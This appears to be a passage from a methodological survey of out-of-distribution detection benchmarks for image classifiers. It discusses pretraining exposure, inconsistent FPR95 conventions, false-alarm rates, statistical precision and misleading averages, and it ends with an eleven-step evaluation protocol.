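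The detector also matters. DICE, which removes the less important connections in the last layer, reached 98.60% with SwAV and 99.74% with the labelled network, but only 86.80% with MoCo v2. Miyai and colleagues recommend applying a detector such as nearest neighbour directly to the pre-trained features, without using the boundaries between the ID classes.

Their finding doesn't mean that networks pre-trained without labels are generally bad at detection. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers, all base-size ViTs. DINOv2, pre-trained without labels and with a last layer trained on top, beat the ordinary supervised network on both near- and far-OOD images. CLIP, used with class names and no further training, was much better than the supervised network on far-OOD images but not consistently better on near-OOD ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that CLIP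 used this way wasn't competitive with ImageNet-1K classifiers on NINCO. None of these comparisons controls for which OOD classes were in CLIP's or DINOv2's training data.

### Controls for prior exposure

The most direct control is to repeat the pretraining without the test classes. *OpenPatch* (2023), which deals with unknown 3D objects, did this by removing every pretraining class that matched or was related to a test class. Performance fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller amount of training data. Training a third network with the same number of unrelated examples removed instead would test that explanation.

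Doing this with ImageNet-21K would be expensive, and with web images it may be impossible to find every example of a class. Researchers can at least name the pretraining data and report results separately for OOD classes that appear in it and classes that don't. They can also include a network of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet-1K.

Whether prior exposure is a fault depends on what the researchers claim. If a company's users mostly submit pictures of common objects, a network that was pretrained on those objects is a sensible choice, and its good results are valid for that use. But they are weak evidence that the detector will reject an object that nobody has photographed before.

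### Two different errors called FPR95

Huang and Li (in the MOS paper), Franc and colleagues, and Rozumnyi and colleagues treat ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected as OOD.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose both give normally distributed scores, with an average of 2 for ID images and 0 for OOD images. Detector A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for ID images and 2 for OOD images, while detector B's have a standard deviation of 2 for ID images and 1 for OOD images.

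| Detector | AUROC | OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted | ID images rejected when 95% of OOD images are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 43% | 90% |
| B | 81% | 90% | 43% |

Detector A has a far better FPR95 by the MOS paper's definition, while detector B does by OpenOOD's. AUROC is the same for both. FPR95 values copied from papers with different conventions therefore can't be compared in one table, and they can't be converted from one convention to the other without the underlying scores.

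### Most alarms can be false

FPR95 doesn't tell a user how many of the detector's alarms will be correct. With ID images as positive, let $f$ be FPR95 and $\pi$ the share of OOD images in use. The detector rejects 5% of ID images, so the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

In the earlier example, with 100 OOD images among 10,000, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% was right in about one alarm in nine. A detector with an FPR95 of 20% does little better, since only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. The same detector looks very different at other proportions:

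| OOD images in use | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

Benchmarks are closest to the last row. When Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet-1K against SSB-hard, 49,000 of the 94,000 images are OOD.

Lowering FPR95 does little to make alarms more reliable when OOD images are rare. If 1% of 10,000 images were OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 of them but also reject 495 ID images, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. If a different threshold rejected 0.5% of ID images and caught half of the OOD images, about half of the alarms would be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure performance at that threshold, so a report for practical use needs results at several thresholds.

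Franc and colleagues point out that the share of OOD images is usually unknown and often changes. They therefore define the goal without it. The user sets the minimum share of ID images to accept, and the system then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,R + \alpha\,\text{FPR}$$

where $R$ is the classifier's error on the ID images it accepts, FPR is the share of OOD images it accepts, and $\alpha$ says how much the user cares about each. They prove that the best decision combines two quantities: the expected error of the prediction, and how much more likely the image is among OOD images than among ID images. MSP estimates only the expected error. Even if a system doesn't use their method, reporting $R$ beside FPR95 would show whether a detector also removes wrong predictions for known classes.

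### How precise is a result?

Each OOD image is either accepted or rejected, so the standard error of FPR95 with $n$ independent images and a fixed threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured FPR95 is largest when the FPR95 is 50%. At that value, it is 1.95 percentage points for the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1K, 5 points for a NINCO class with 100 images, 0.65 points for the whole of NINCO, and 0.23 points for SSB-hard. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

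These figures include the error from the choice of images but not from the choice of classes. If a detector's FPR95 has a standard deviation of 25 points across classes, its average on a new version of NINCO with 64 different classes would typically differ from the long-run average by 25/√64, or about 3 points. That is almost five times the error calculated from the number of images, so adding thousands of photographs of the same 64 classes would make the average only slightly more precise.

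When two detectors score the same images, only the images they disagree on affect the difference in FPR95. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 655 images, with detector A wrongly accepting 39 and detector B the other 21. Their FPR95 values then differ by 18/655, or 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Treating the results as if they came from separate images would give a standard error of up to 2.8 points and could lead readers to miss a real difference.

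Results also vary between training runs. OpenGAN, a detector that trains a generative network on the classifier's features, had an average far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs. A single run would be a very unreliable estimate of such a method's performance.

### What an average can hide

EVA02-L, with the best of 21 detectors chosen for each test set, had an FPR95 of 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The average of the two, 33%, is far from both results. Adding another easy test set to a benchmark also lowers the overall average without any change to the detector.

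Averages over classes have the same problem. The ViT with the best average FPR95 on NINCO using the Mahalanobis detector, 27.5%, accepted 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 73% of the chicken quesadillas. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class, along with a curve showing the share of classes below each FPR95 value. For another ViT, such a curve showed that MaxLogit's advantage over MSP came mainly from the easier classes, and that the two were about equal on the hardest.

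The average excludes the 17 synthetic unit-tests. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With one ViT, ViM accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones. A blocked or broken camera could produce such images, so a user would want to know about this failure even if ViM had the best average on photographs.

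### A protocol for large-scale tests

1. Say whether the detector should find new classes, wrong predictions or both, and whether a known object in the background makes an image ID. Otherwise the same decision can count as a success in one test and an error in another.
2. Use OOD images that people have checked one by one for every ID class. This prevents a detector from losing points for recognising a known object.
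3. Include OOD images from the same source as the ID images, and test altered images of known classes separately. This exposes detectors that respond to style instead of content.
4. Choose all settings, prompts and saved networks on images whose classes and sources don't appear in the test, then fix them. Repeat the tuning with a second set of images to see whether the ranking depends on the first.
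5. Keep the classes of any outlier training images out of the test, and say how similar they are to the test classes. This prevents a method from passing by learning the "unknown" classes in advance.
6. Name all pretraining data, report familiar and unfamiliar OOD classes separately, and include a network without the extra pretraining. Readers can then judge how far a result depends on prior exposure.
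7. Use ImageNet-200 only to discard weak methods, and compare the rest on ImageNet-1K with several architectures and training methods. This avoids choosing a detector that happens to suit one network.
8. Compare every new detector with MSP and relative Mahalanobis++ on the same classifier. If a method changes the training, give an ordinary classifier the same amount of extra training, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the method with that of the schedule.
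9. Report AUROC and FPR95, and write out which images count as positive. Add the expected share of correct alarms for several proportions of OOD images, so that nobody mistakes a low FPR95 for a low rate of false alarms.
10. Publish results for each dataset and class, with sampling errors and the variation between training runs, and list failed unit-tests separately. This keeps a good average from hiding a serious failure or a lucky run.
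11. Report scoring time and memory. Zhang and colleagues found that some detectors take orders of magnitude longer than MSP, which can rule them out however accurate they are.
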